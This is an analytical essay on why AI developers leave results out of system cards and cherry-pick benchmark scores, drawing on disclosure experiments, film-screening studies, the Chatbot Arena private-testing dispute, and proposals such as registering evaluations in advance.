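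A leading AI developer might leave out an easy test that every serious model now passes, because customers already know from other sources that its model is good. This is called countersignalling. It can't explain silence about training data or dangerous capabilities, because customers have no independent reviews of those to consult. They can't distinguish a developer that skips its safety tests from one that is too confident to mention the results.

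#### Fear of setting a precedent

A developer that publishes a good result this year may have to explain any silence next year. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, modelled disclosure as an implicit promise to disclose again, which makes firms less willing to start. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, showed that a firm may hide good news along with bad so that people infer little from its silence. Grubb's examples include Google's refusal to give analysts quarterly earnings forecasts.

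Bederson and colleagues tested this explanation on the restaurants they studied and found no support for it. If restaurants stay silent for fear of setting a precedent, those whose results vary most from one inspection to the next should be the least likely to publish. But among restaurants with an A grade, those that published had more variable records than those that didn't.

The evidence from AI is mixed on whether disclosing once creates pressure to keep disclosing. Critics of Google's missing model card in 2025 cited its earlier reports against it, so publishing did create expectations. Google's stated policy of publishing a fuller safety report once per model family would also limit what it had to publish later. But AI21 Labs and OpenAI have stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. If companies can stop so easily, they have less reason to fear disclosing in the first place.

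### Telling a legitimate reason from a convenient one

A developer hiding a problem can give the same reasons for silence as one protecting legitimate secrets. An outsider can start by asking whether the stated reason explains why that particular information is missing.

| Reason | What it could justify withholding | What it doesn't cover | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, the mix of data | The number of attempts behind a score | Whether an auditor has seen the details in confidence |
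| Legal risk | A list of data sources | Results of safety tests | Whether developers with licensed data publish their lists |
| Misuse | Steps of a weapons test, design of a filter | Whether the test took place, and its broad result | Whether other developers publish such results safely |
| No information | The result | The fact that there is no result | Whether the developer states that it hasn't tested |

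Confidential review is the most useful of these checks. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a summary without the sensitive details and giving the full version to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A developer can also round a sensitive figure or report it after a short delay. These arrangements protect secrets from competitors and attackers, so a developer that refuses them can't justify its silence by the need to protect those secrets.

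Arrangements for confidential disclosure already exist in some form. For a report published in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside testing group, access to their most capable internal models. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, confidentiality doesn't protect a developer whose practices are poor, because the regulator may still find them inadequate. A refusal to disclose even in confidence is therefore evidence about the developer's practices.

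Timing can also help readers tell a real trade secret from an excuse to hide bad results. A real trade secret is worth protecting whether the results are good or bad. If a developer publishes the error rate for one model and calls it proprietary for the next, readers have reason to suspect that the newer model did worse. A single change like this is weak evidence, because the company's competitive position may also have changed.

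### Omissions that these models don't explain

The cost model explains secrecy about computing power and training data reasonably well. Dye's model and the choice not to test can explain some of the missing risk results. None of the three explains late cards well. Google said in 2025 that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety, so it had something to report at launch, and any secrets in the report would have been worth almost as much a few weeks later. The time needed to write and approve a document may be enough to explain the delay.

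The two standard models of disclosure also do not easily explain why some developers volunteer bad news. In both, a seller discloses only results above a threshold, yet Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on its own AI models, and OpenAI reported that its classifier missed more of the abusive images of Black children. Smith describes the same problem in finance, where managers announce bad news more often than the models predict. Possible reasons include that managers want to seem forthcoming and that they fear investors will sue if bad news comes too late. Both could apply to AI developers, which deal repeatedly with the same customers and regulators.

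Missing evaluation details are the hardest omission to explain. A developer that publishes a score knows which version of the test it used, how many attempts it allowed and how long the answers could be. Stating these facts takes a line or two, tells competitors very little and wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. If the unravelling argument held, any developer that had tested its model under strict conditions would say so. Most don't, which suggests they don't expect readers to judge them worse for the omission.

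## What readers conclude from an omission

Developers who leave out a test condition that would take one line to state seem to expect that readers won't hold it against them. Laboratory experiments suggest they are largely right. People judge a silent seller more harshly, but not harshly enough, and sellers who realise this can profit by hiding poor results. Outside the laboratory, many buyers draw no conclusion because they never read the document or don't notice the gap.

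### The secret number game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, turned Grossman and Milgrom's argument into a game. They had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play it for 45 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, which produced 7,290 pairings. In each round, every sender was paired with a receiver and saw a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half point.

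Receivers earned more the closer they came to the truth, while senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. A sender's payoff was

110 − 20 × (5 − guess)^1.4

so a guess of 1 cost the sender 29 units of the game's currency, a guess of 2 earned 17 and a guess of 3 earned 57.

The game removed the reasons economists have proposed for why good sellers might stay silent. Reporting was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and chosen to leave the message blank. If everyone reasons perfectly, receivers guess 1 when the message is blank, and senders report every number above 1.

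| Secret number | Predicted share of senders reporting it | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% |
| 3 | 100% | 81% |
| 2 | 100% | 44.5% |
| 1 | Any share, since the sender gains nothing either way | 11% |

Without feedback between rounds, receivers who saw a blank guessed about 2.25 on average. They would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, if they had drawn no conclusion from the blank. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, read this kind of result as evidence that people are not sceptical enough, a weaker claim than that they ignore selection altogether.

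Guessing 1 would also have been a mistake, because these senders hid many 2s and some 3s. The hidden numbers averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, so receivers guessed about half a point too high on average. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most came out near one extreme or the other. Some allowed almost fully for the senders' choices, while others behaved as if a hidden number were as likely to be a 5 as a 1.

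Half a point was enough for silence to benefit senders with low numbers. A sender with a 1 could expect a guess of about 2.25 by staying silent, and a sender with a 2 gained slightly, but a sender with a 3 lost. When asked afterwards what receivers had guessed on seeing a blank, senders who had played without feedback gave averages of 2.27 and 2.14 in the two groups, very close to the actual average. Receivers were worse at judging senders. They thought senders had reported only about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 42%, so they overestimated how often a blank concealed a middling number.

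### Why feedback mattered

In some sessions, players learned the secret number after every round, whether or not the sender had reported it. The table compares them with players who also switched between the two roles but did not get this feedback.

| Group | Rounds | Average guess after silence | Average hidden number | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1–15 | 2.46 | 1.88 | 0.58 |
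| No feedback | 31–45 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Feedback | 1–15 | 2.19 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| Feedback | 31–45 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Over all 45 rounds, receivers who got feedback guessed 1.90 on average when senders stayed silent. By the end, the receivers' error had almost disappeared, and senders hid little except the worst numbers.

Other remedies did much less. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one further decision, receivers made errors of about the same size, so carelessness over small sums can't explain the errors. They also showed some players how often everyone in their session had reported and hidden each number. Players could have worked out the average hidden number from those totals, but their guesses didn't improve. This is discouraging for public scoreboards such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives buyers less information than those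 totals gave players because it counts omissions without revealing what was omitted.

Buyers of AI rarely get feedback as good as the players did, especially about credence attributes such as the origin of the training data. A small firm might wait months for its first rare failure, and would then have to connect it to an omission from a card that it may not have read before buying. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1.

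### Films that critics couldn't see

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before release, but they sometimes withhold it from critics until it opens to the public. Neither cost nor ignorance of the film's quality easily explains this. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, the main study of the practice, put the cost of screenings for critics in the thousands of dollars, against a median production budget of $35 million. Studios also test nearly every film on an audience first, so they know roughly how good it is.

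Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012) reports that studios denied critics advance screenings of about 11% of the 1,414 films that had a wide American release from 2000 to 2009. Critics later gave these films an average score of 30 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample, and no withheld film scored above 67. A moviegoer who noticed that a film had no reviews therefore had good reason to expect it to be bad.

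Many moviegoers apparently didn't infer that a film was poor when its studio withheld it from critics before release. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) analysed 1,303 films and found that withholding a film was associated with 10–30% more domestic box office revenue, after allowing for quality and other differences. Audiences were then disappointed. In a draft of the paper, which used a smaller sample, they rated withheld films 0.4 points out of 10 lower than other films that critics had liked equally. The draft found no extra revenue from DVDs, which went on sale long after the reviews had come out.

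Brown and colleagues concede that the result may partly reflect which films studios choose to withhold from critics. A studio might, for instance, withhold films whose fans ignore reviews anyway. But those fans would have no particular reason to be disappointed, so the low audience ratings favour the explanation that some people expected too much.

If hiding a bad film pays, studios should have done it far more often than they did. The best-fitting model in the draft implies that moviegoers reason about one step ahead, while studios act as if moviegoers reason about eight steps ahead. Sellers who overestimate their audience in this way disclose bad news they could have profitably withheld, and some AI developers may be doing the same.

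### One number shown and another hidden

A model card usually reports some attributes and omits others. This should make the omissions look worse, since the developer has shown it can publish results. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this in *Hiding a Flaw?* with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played the secret number game as before, without feedback. The other half played a version in which senders saw two independent numbers and could report both, one or neither, and receivers guessed each number separately.

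Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other number was reported. They predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 for the hidden number in that case, and 1.97 if both were hidden. Senders with two numbers also reported more of their low ones, disclosing 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when there was only one number.

Receivers were no more suspicious in the two-number game than in the one-number game. Their average guess about a hidden number was 2.58, compared with 2.25 in the one-number game. When senders reported just one of their two numbers, the hidden one averaged 1.83, but receivers guessed about 2.6. In 78% of these cases the sender had shown the higher number and hidden the lower, but receivers treated the decision to show one number as unrelated to the decision to hide the other.

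If readers of model cards reason the same way, a developer can publish excellent capability scores and omit its risk results without making anyone more suspicious about risk. The two numbers in the experiment were unrelated, but a team that builds a capable model could also be good at testing it, so real readers may have some grounds for reasoning this way.

The senders also made a mistake. They disclosed more bad numbers than was profitable because they wrongly expected receivers to be sceptical. The same mistake may be another reason why some developers volunteer unflattering findings, which the standard models of disclosure struggle to explain. Those developers could stop if they learned how forgiving their readers were.

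### The case that nobody reads disclosures

Every receiver in these experiments looked at the screen, but the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most people never look at the disclosures they receive. They made the case in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, and summarised it in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). They criticise laws that require one party to a transaction to inform the other, such as the rules on mortgage paperwork.

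Some argue that people skip disclosures because both the facts and the language are complicated. Buyers who need protection because they lack expertise also lack the expertise to use the document. Shortening each document doesn't solve the problem, because people receive too many of them. An American consumer agency designed improved mortgage forms that did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower completing a real loan receives at least 50 forms, only one of which is the agency's.

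Well-educated people also leave disclosures unread. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, repeats its story about Richard Posner, one of America's best-known judges, who admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them. The book is also sceptical of simplifying disclosures. A loan's annual percentage rate is easy to read, but it isn't enough for a borrower to decide whether to accept a penalty for repaying early. Similarly, a headline benchmark score is easy to absorb but leaves out most of what a particular customer needs to know.

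Bubb accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that lawmakers should abandon disclosure, and would rather test which disclosures work. Ginger Jin, who ran the secret number experiment, replied in The Regulatory Review that disclosure can change what sellers do even if buyers never respond to it.

Recent interviews support that reply. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker, reports interviews with 20 mutual fund professionals. The interviewees agreed that few ordinary investors read a fund's prospectus, but said that writing and updating it every year forced departments to compare the fund's disclosures with its conduct, and gave lawyers the authority to stop managers who strayed from the stated strategy. People who prepare disclosures for a living may overrate their value. Lytton and Tucker also attribute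 the effect partly to the threat of enforcement and lawsuits, so an AI developer that faces neither might not get the same discipline from writing a system card.

### Readers who read for others

The most common defence of long documents is that specialists read them and pass on what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that such intermediaries, where they exist and are reliable, can do their work without a disclosure law. *The Political Economy of Transparency* gives a reason to doubt this. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors have an interest in finding missing information, but they can't compel anyone to disclose it.

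Both sides are right about AI, but for different kinds of information. An outside tester can measure how well a model does mathematics without reading its model card. But intermediaries depend on what the developer publishes about the training data and its own pre-release tests.

No one seems to have published figures on who reads system cards. An average card is around 30,000 words long and takes about two hours to read, which probably rules out most customers. The readers who comment publicly are specialists, and they look for different things. Mowshowitz looks for changes since the last card. Free Systems looked for results that it could compare across developers, and found few. Fortune's reporters needed to know only whether a card existed.

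In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that one document can't serve everyone. They write that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who want to know where the serious risks lie and who is responsible for them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it. The organisation has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, so both have a stake in the subject.

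The evidence is better for officials who buy AI for American cities and counties. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent records requests to 42 public agencies and found that governments lacked basic facts about the AI systems they were using, such as what data the systems were trained on. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet was meant to help, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Officials want to use it to check a product before they buy, while vendors often see it as marketing. Early reports from coalition members suggest that governments often struggle to interpret the answers.

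Kuehnert and colleagues had AI specialists score the completed FactSheets because procurement staff might lack the technical knowledge. It is unknown how many officials would have noticed the missing performance results on their own, even though every vendor gets the same questions.

### Noticing what isn't there

In the laboratory, the receiver could tell from a blank message area that the sender had withheld a number. A system card has no such area because its developer chooses the headings, so readers may see no sign of a test that the developer ran and left out.

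Journalists notice a missing card quickly, as Fortune did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To notice a missing item, a reader needs something to compare the card with:

- The previous card from the same developer works if the item used to be there. That is how Wan and colleagues could tell that OpenAI had stopped naming its provider of computing power.
- A competitor's card works if the competitor publishes the item. It is no help with omissions that nearly everyone makes, such as the settings behind test scores.
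- A checklist works for whatever is on it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way of reporting how an evaluation was done, which would make some of these gaps visible.

Software could do much of the comparing, but *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) points out that most system cards are PDFs or web pages and very few have a fixed structure that a program can read. Once cards share a format, a tool can make gaps obvious simply by displaying empty fields, as ROOST's review tool does for the cards of child-safety classifiers.

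### How far professional readers help

A simple extension of the earlier models shows what expert readers could achieve. Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free and every developer knows its own quality. A share *n* of the buyers is naive and assumes that a silent developer is average, at 1/2. The rest reason correctly and value it at *T*/2, where *T* is the highest quality that any developer hides. A silent developer receives the average of these valuations, weighted by the size of each group, and a developer at the threshold must do equally well either way:

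*T* = *n* × 1/2 + (1 − *n*) × *T*/2

which gives *T* = *n* ÷ (1 + *n*).

| Naive buyers | Highest quality that a developer hides |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.09 |

Because quality is spread evenly, the right-hand column also shows the share of developers that stay silent. If all buyers are naive, half of developers stay silent. If nine-tenths of the money comes from buyers who read carefully or follow advisers who do, fewer than one in ten developers stays silent, and the remaining naive buyers benefit from disclosures they never demanded. This would fit the high transparency scores of developers that sell mainly to businesses.

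The benefit disappears if careful buyers can get the information privately. A bank can ask a developer for test results under a confidentiality agreement, and the public card can stay as empty as before. The experts' conclusions must also reach other buyers. Film critics and reporters knew what it meant when a studio withheld a film, yet withheld films still earned more than comparable ones.

Professional readers make naivety a less convincing explanation for omissions, especially conspicuous ones that large customers care about, such as a missing card for a major model. They make the least difference for evaluation details, which almost nobody publishes and few readers would know to look for.

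Even readers who are sceptical of an omission may not act on it. Critics saw at once that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, but a customer could agree with them and still buy the model because it wrote good code. In the secret number game, receivers lost money whenever they misjudged a number that the sender had withheld. But a company choosing a chatbot loses nothing directly if the developer has hidden a poor result on weapons tests, because the harm would fall on other people. Developers can therefore rely on customers' indifference to such omissions as well as their naivety, and better-informed customers wouldn't necessarily behave differently.

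## Reporting only the best results

A developer that runs a test ten times and publishes only the best score can make its model card misleading even though every number on it is true. Economists call this selection, as distinct from concealment. Unlike hiding a result, it leaves no gap that a careful reader might notice.

Developers can report only the best result from repeated runs of one test, or from several prompts, model versions or tests. A card that shows a model ahead on eight benchmarks means much less if the developer ran forty. Selection can also happen without bad faith, as when an engineer keeps adjusting the prompt until the score looks right and then stops.

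### How much the best run exaggerates

A language model's answers are partly random, so its score changes a little each time it takes a test. Suppose a model averages 80%, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the runs are independent, the best of *N* runs will on average be

80 + 2 × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

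| Runs, *N* | *m*(*N*) | Average best score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5% | 4.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten runs, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 1.4 points. Picking the best of ten runs can be enough to reverse a ranking. If a competitor's model truly averages 82% and the competitor runs the test once, its published score will be lower than that best-of-ten score about two times in three.

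Selection would do less harm if readers knew *N*, the number of results the sender chose from. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, showed that when errors are normally distributed, a reader who knows *N* can correct for the selection and ends up better informed than by a single result picked at random. In the example, best-of-ten scores vary by about 1.2 points, compared with 2 points for single runs, so subtracting 3.1 points from the best score gives a fairly accurate estimate. The average of all ten runs would be more accurate, varying by about 0.6 points.

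The effect of selection on readers depends on the shape of the errors. If they follow an exponential distribution, which makes extreme good luck more common, selection harms even a reader who knows *N*, the number of tries. Di Tillio and colleagues also found that uncertainty about *N* tends to make readers worse off. A reader who sees a score of 84.5% without knowing *N* can't tell whether the model averages 84.5% or averages 80% and scored 84.5% on the best of 50 tries.

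### The best *K* of *N*

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, built an experiment on the version of Milgrom's model in which the salesman can pass on only a few facts. Their model works as follows:

1. A sender knows whether the truth is good or bad and sees *N* pieces of evidence. Favourable evidence is more likely when the truth is good, but some turns up when the truth is bad.
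2. The sender can show up to *K* pieces and can't falsify them. *K* may be small because readers have little time, space is short or checking is expensive.
3. A receiver sees what the sender shows and estimates the truth. The receiver gains from being accurate, and the sender gains from a high estimate.

Farina and colleagues study a solution in which the sender shows the *K* most favourable pieces of evidence, and the receiver assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece shown. When *K* equals *N*, the sender can show every piece, so it can be selective only by concealing some. When *N* is much larger than *K*, the sender has enough good evidence that it doesn't need to show fewer than *K* pieces.

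In the experiment, the truth was the colour of an urn, red (good) or yellow (bad) with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had 45% As and 10% Ds, and the yellow urn had the reverse, 10% As and 45% Ds. Suppose the sender may show one ball and always shows the best. The chance that *N* draws include at least one A is 1 − 0.55^*N* for the red urn and 1 − 0.9^*N* for the yellow one. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the urn is red when the sender shows an A:

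| Balls drawn, *N* | Red urn yields an A | Yellow urn yields an A | Chance of a red urn after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

With 50 balls, an A tells the receiver nothing that a coin toss wouldn't, because almost every sender has one to show.

A larger *N* can help the receiver because a poor result becomes more informative. If the best of ten balls is only a B, the probability that the urn is yellow is about 99%. But poor results become rarer as *N* grows, and the value of the message eventually falls to zero.

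### What senders and receivers did

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. Each played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, in one of six versions of the game. The versions differed in how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender drew (the same number as could be shown, 10 or 50). Both players knew these numbers, and after each round they saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had drawn.

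The table covers the last 15 rounds. For the grade, an A counts as 4 and a D or a blank as 1. The correlation measures how closely receivers' guesses followed the urn's true colour, with 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for guesses unrelated to the colour.

| Balls the sender could show | Spaces filled | Average grade shown | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation | Receivers' average overestimate |
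|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 6.6 points |
| 1 of 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 11.7 points |
| 1 of 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 10.0 points |
| 3 of 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 5.2 points |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 5.3 points |
| 3 of 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 12.1 points |

Senders with no spare balls left about a third of the spaces blank, while those with 10 or 50 balls filled almost all the spaces and used better balls. Across all six versions, 56% of senders followed the fully selective strategy in at least four-fifths of these rounds.

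Receivers partly understood that senders were choosing which ball to show. When a sender who had drawn one ball showed an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which was correct. When the sender had drawn 50 balls, they lowered their estimate to 64%, but an A from a fully selective sender would justify only 50%.

Receivers overestimated by similar amounts whether the sender had concealed evidence or selected it. Selection caused more overestimation overall because it was much more common. Real readers are probably easier to mislead than these receivers, who knew *N* and saw every discarded ball at the end of the round.

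#### Senders who held back their best evidence

In the game where senders chose three of 50 balls to show, 17% of them gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, although they almost certainly had three As to choose from. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the senders who selected freely.

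These senders help explain why messages in the 50-ball games carried more information than the theory predicted. But they can't protect readers on their own. An A from an honest sender looks the same as an A from a selective one, so a sceptical receiver has to discount both.

#### Why a duty to publish *K* results does little

A law against concealment would require senders to fill every space. In the games with 10 or 50 balls, senders already filled at least 95% of the spaces, so the law would change almost nothing. Similarly, a developer that had to publish three safety results could comply by publishing its best three.

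Compulsory disclosure brought little benefit even where concealment was common. When Farina and colleagues simulated it in the game with a single ball, the correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the compulsory evidence correctly on average. One reason is that deception-averse senders sometimes withheld a *good* ball when the urn was yellow, and compulsory disclosure would force them to show it.

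Requiring more results helps if the pool is small. When senders had ten balls, requiring them to report three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a change small enough to be due to chance. A longer model card is therefore more informative only if the developer hasn't run far more tests than the card reports.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

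Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. Its operator, LMArena, now calls itself Arena.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, the group collected 5,864 pairings of models from the leaderboard's site and prompted the unnamed models to name their developers. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. These counts rely on the models' answers, which can be wrong. The group disclosed that several members worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

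#### How much a developer could gain

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation of private testing. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of the findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text of the revised paper. These results must come from different assumptions, because the gain is the standard deviation of the variants' scores multiplied by *m*(*N*), and the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points while the second implies about 27.

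Arena replied that the spread in the original plot was arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. The simulation is good evidence that private testing can raise a score, but not good evidence of the size of the increase.

The group also ran two tests on the real leaderboard:

| Models submitted | Scores | Models ranked between them |
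|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

Arena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

Arena's better argument is that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is one purpose of a benchmark. Luck and real improvement can both contribute to a winning score. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck added random error with the same standard deviation, the best-scoring variant would on average score about 28 points above the typical one. About half of that lead would be real, and new votes would gradually remove the rest.

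However, the real half is an improvement only as judged by Arena's voters, and new votes can't help if the score belongs to a different model from the one released. Meta's Llama 4 entry had this problem. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added Meta's publicly released version. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

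#### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large developers and said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised clearer rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, contains several safeguards. If a developer tested a model before release, the model's score is preliminary until enough new votes have come in. To have a score listed before the official release, a developer must confirm in writing that it will release the model it tested. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the result.

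Developers can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this arrangement. Neither version requires anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried.

Outsiders would struggle to work out that number. LMArena's older rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, applied the label "anonymous" to any data the site released about models that never reached the leaderboard. Pre-release testing is also widespread. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

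### Evaluation details as clues to *N*

Evaluation details help a reader estimate how many results a developer chose from:

- The number of runs, and whether the score is their average or their maximum, shows how much luck could have contributed.
- The exact model version shows whether the developer used one model throughout or picked a different one for each test.
- The prompt, and how the developer arrived at it, shows whether there was a search for wording that raised the score.
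- The list of tests the developer ran, including those it left out, shows how the published ones compare with the rest.

The unravelling argument implies that a developer that ran a test only once would say so, but published results usually leave out even the basic settings.

One obstacle to reporting the number of runs, *N*, is that it is harder to prove than a score. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a test, but discarded runs leave no trace outside the company. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a developer that truthfully reports a single run from one that ran the test 50 times and lied about it.

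Reporting only the best results can hurt developers as well as readers. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a "rat race" in which readers expect selection and discount every result accordingly. A sender that tests only once has its result discounted too, even though it gained nothing from selection, so senders pay for extra tests to keep up. In their clearest case, these tests benefit nobody, and the sender would do better if it could prove how many it had run. Honest developers therefore have a reason to want a way to prove *N*.

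### Registering tests in advance

Drug trials had a similar problem, because researchers could measure many outcomes and publish only the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling the first patient. The registry entry names the main outcome, so readers can see whether the researchers later changed it or never reported it.

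An AI developer could likewise register the model version, test, prompt and number of runs before it started. Readers could then see if any results were missing, so reporting only the best ones would again mean visibly withholding the rest. Readers may still be too forgiving of omissions, but journalists and competitors could at least find them.

The main objection to registering AI tests in advance is that they are easy to rehearse. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients, doctors and ethical approval. But a developer can run many benchmarks privately in an afternoon, and could try 50 times before registering the 51st attempt.

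Registration would still remove much of the luck. In the earlier example, the best of 50 runs averaged 84.5%, but the registered run, as a new draw, would average 80% again. Registration would not remove the benefit of adjusting the prompt or the model to suit those particular questions. Removing that benefit requires questions the developer hasn't seen, which an outside tester would have to keep secret.

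A public entry could also reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The registry could avoid this by keeping each entry sealed until the model's release. If the developer cancelled the model, the registry would need to open the entry after a fixed period, because otherwise a developer could hide a bad result by cancelling a model and releasing it under another name.

### A fixed list of tests

If every developer had to report the same 20 tests, much as food makers must report the same nutrients, none could leave out the tests where its model did badly.

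But developers would train their models to do well on the list. Singh and colleagues showed how much this can raise a score by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without data from Chatbot Arena won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Chatbot Arena data won 49.9%. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the first copy scored 66.5% and the second 65.9%.

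Arena objected that the experiment is poor evidence about Chatbot Arena's live leaderboard because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. That difference does weaken the evidence, but the experiment still shows how a developer could prepare for a test it knew was coming.

A fixed list of tests may also discard useful information. In the urn game, a receiver who interpreted the messages perfectly would have learned more from the best three of ten balls (a correlation of 0.82) than from three balls the sender hadn't selected (0.73). An AI developer may know which unusual test best reveals a new danger, and a list written two years earlier wouldn't include it. Requiring a core set of tests and letting developers add others would reduce this problem. A developer could still run each required test 50 times and report only the best result, so the list would also need a rule about repeated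 runs.

### Reporting every run

Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and limit how many a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Developers would then gain little from testing extra variants, because everyone could see the lower scores too.

LMArena defends private tests as a way for developers to experiment and learn what to release. If every failed experiment became public, some developers would test less or move their tests in-house, where outsiders couldn't count them. Any duty to publish results might similarly reduce testing.

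Readers also have limited time, and a list of 500 runs would make the few that matter hard to find. A summary such as "ten runs, average 80.0%, standard deviation 2.0" fits on one line and removes any benefit from picking the best run.

Developers could still exploit the definition of a run by leaving out attempts they classed as warm-ups or stopped early because the score looked poor. Registration would make this harder, as would a platform that kept its own records. Arena runs the tests on its site, so it can count each developer's private variants and could publish the totals without relying on what developers report.

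## Who checks what a developer reports

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller can withhold the truth but can't falsify it. This assumption holds only if someone can check the seller's statements and the seller loses something if caught lying. A maker of frozen lasagna meets both conditions. An AI developer meets them for some statements in its system card, but hardly at all for those about danger.

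### What it takes to check a claim

The FDA can check the sodium figure on a label without the manufacturer's help, because the food is already on sale. If a laboratory test finds more sodium than the agency's limit allows, the agency can ask a court to seize the product.

| Statement | How an outsider could measure it | Agreed tolerance | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "850 mg of sodium" | Laboratory analysis | 120% of the label | Seizure, bad publicity |
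| "80% on this benchmark" | Running the test again | None | Embarrassment, if anyone reruns it |
| "We trained only on licensed data" | Reading the developer's records | None | Lawsuits, if copyright owners find out |
| "The model can't help make a nerve agent" | Tests by specialists | The developer's own threshold | Mainly reputation, apart from penalties in some recent laws |

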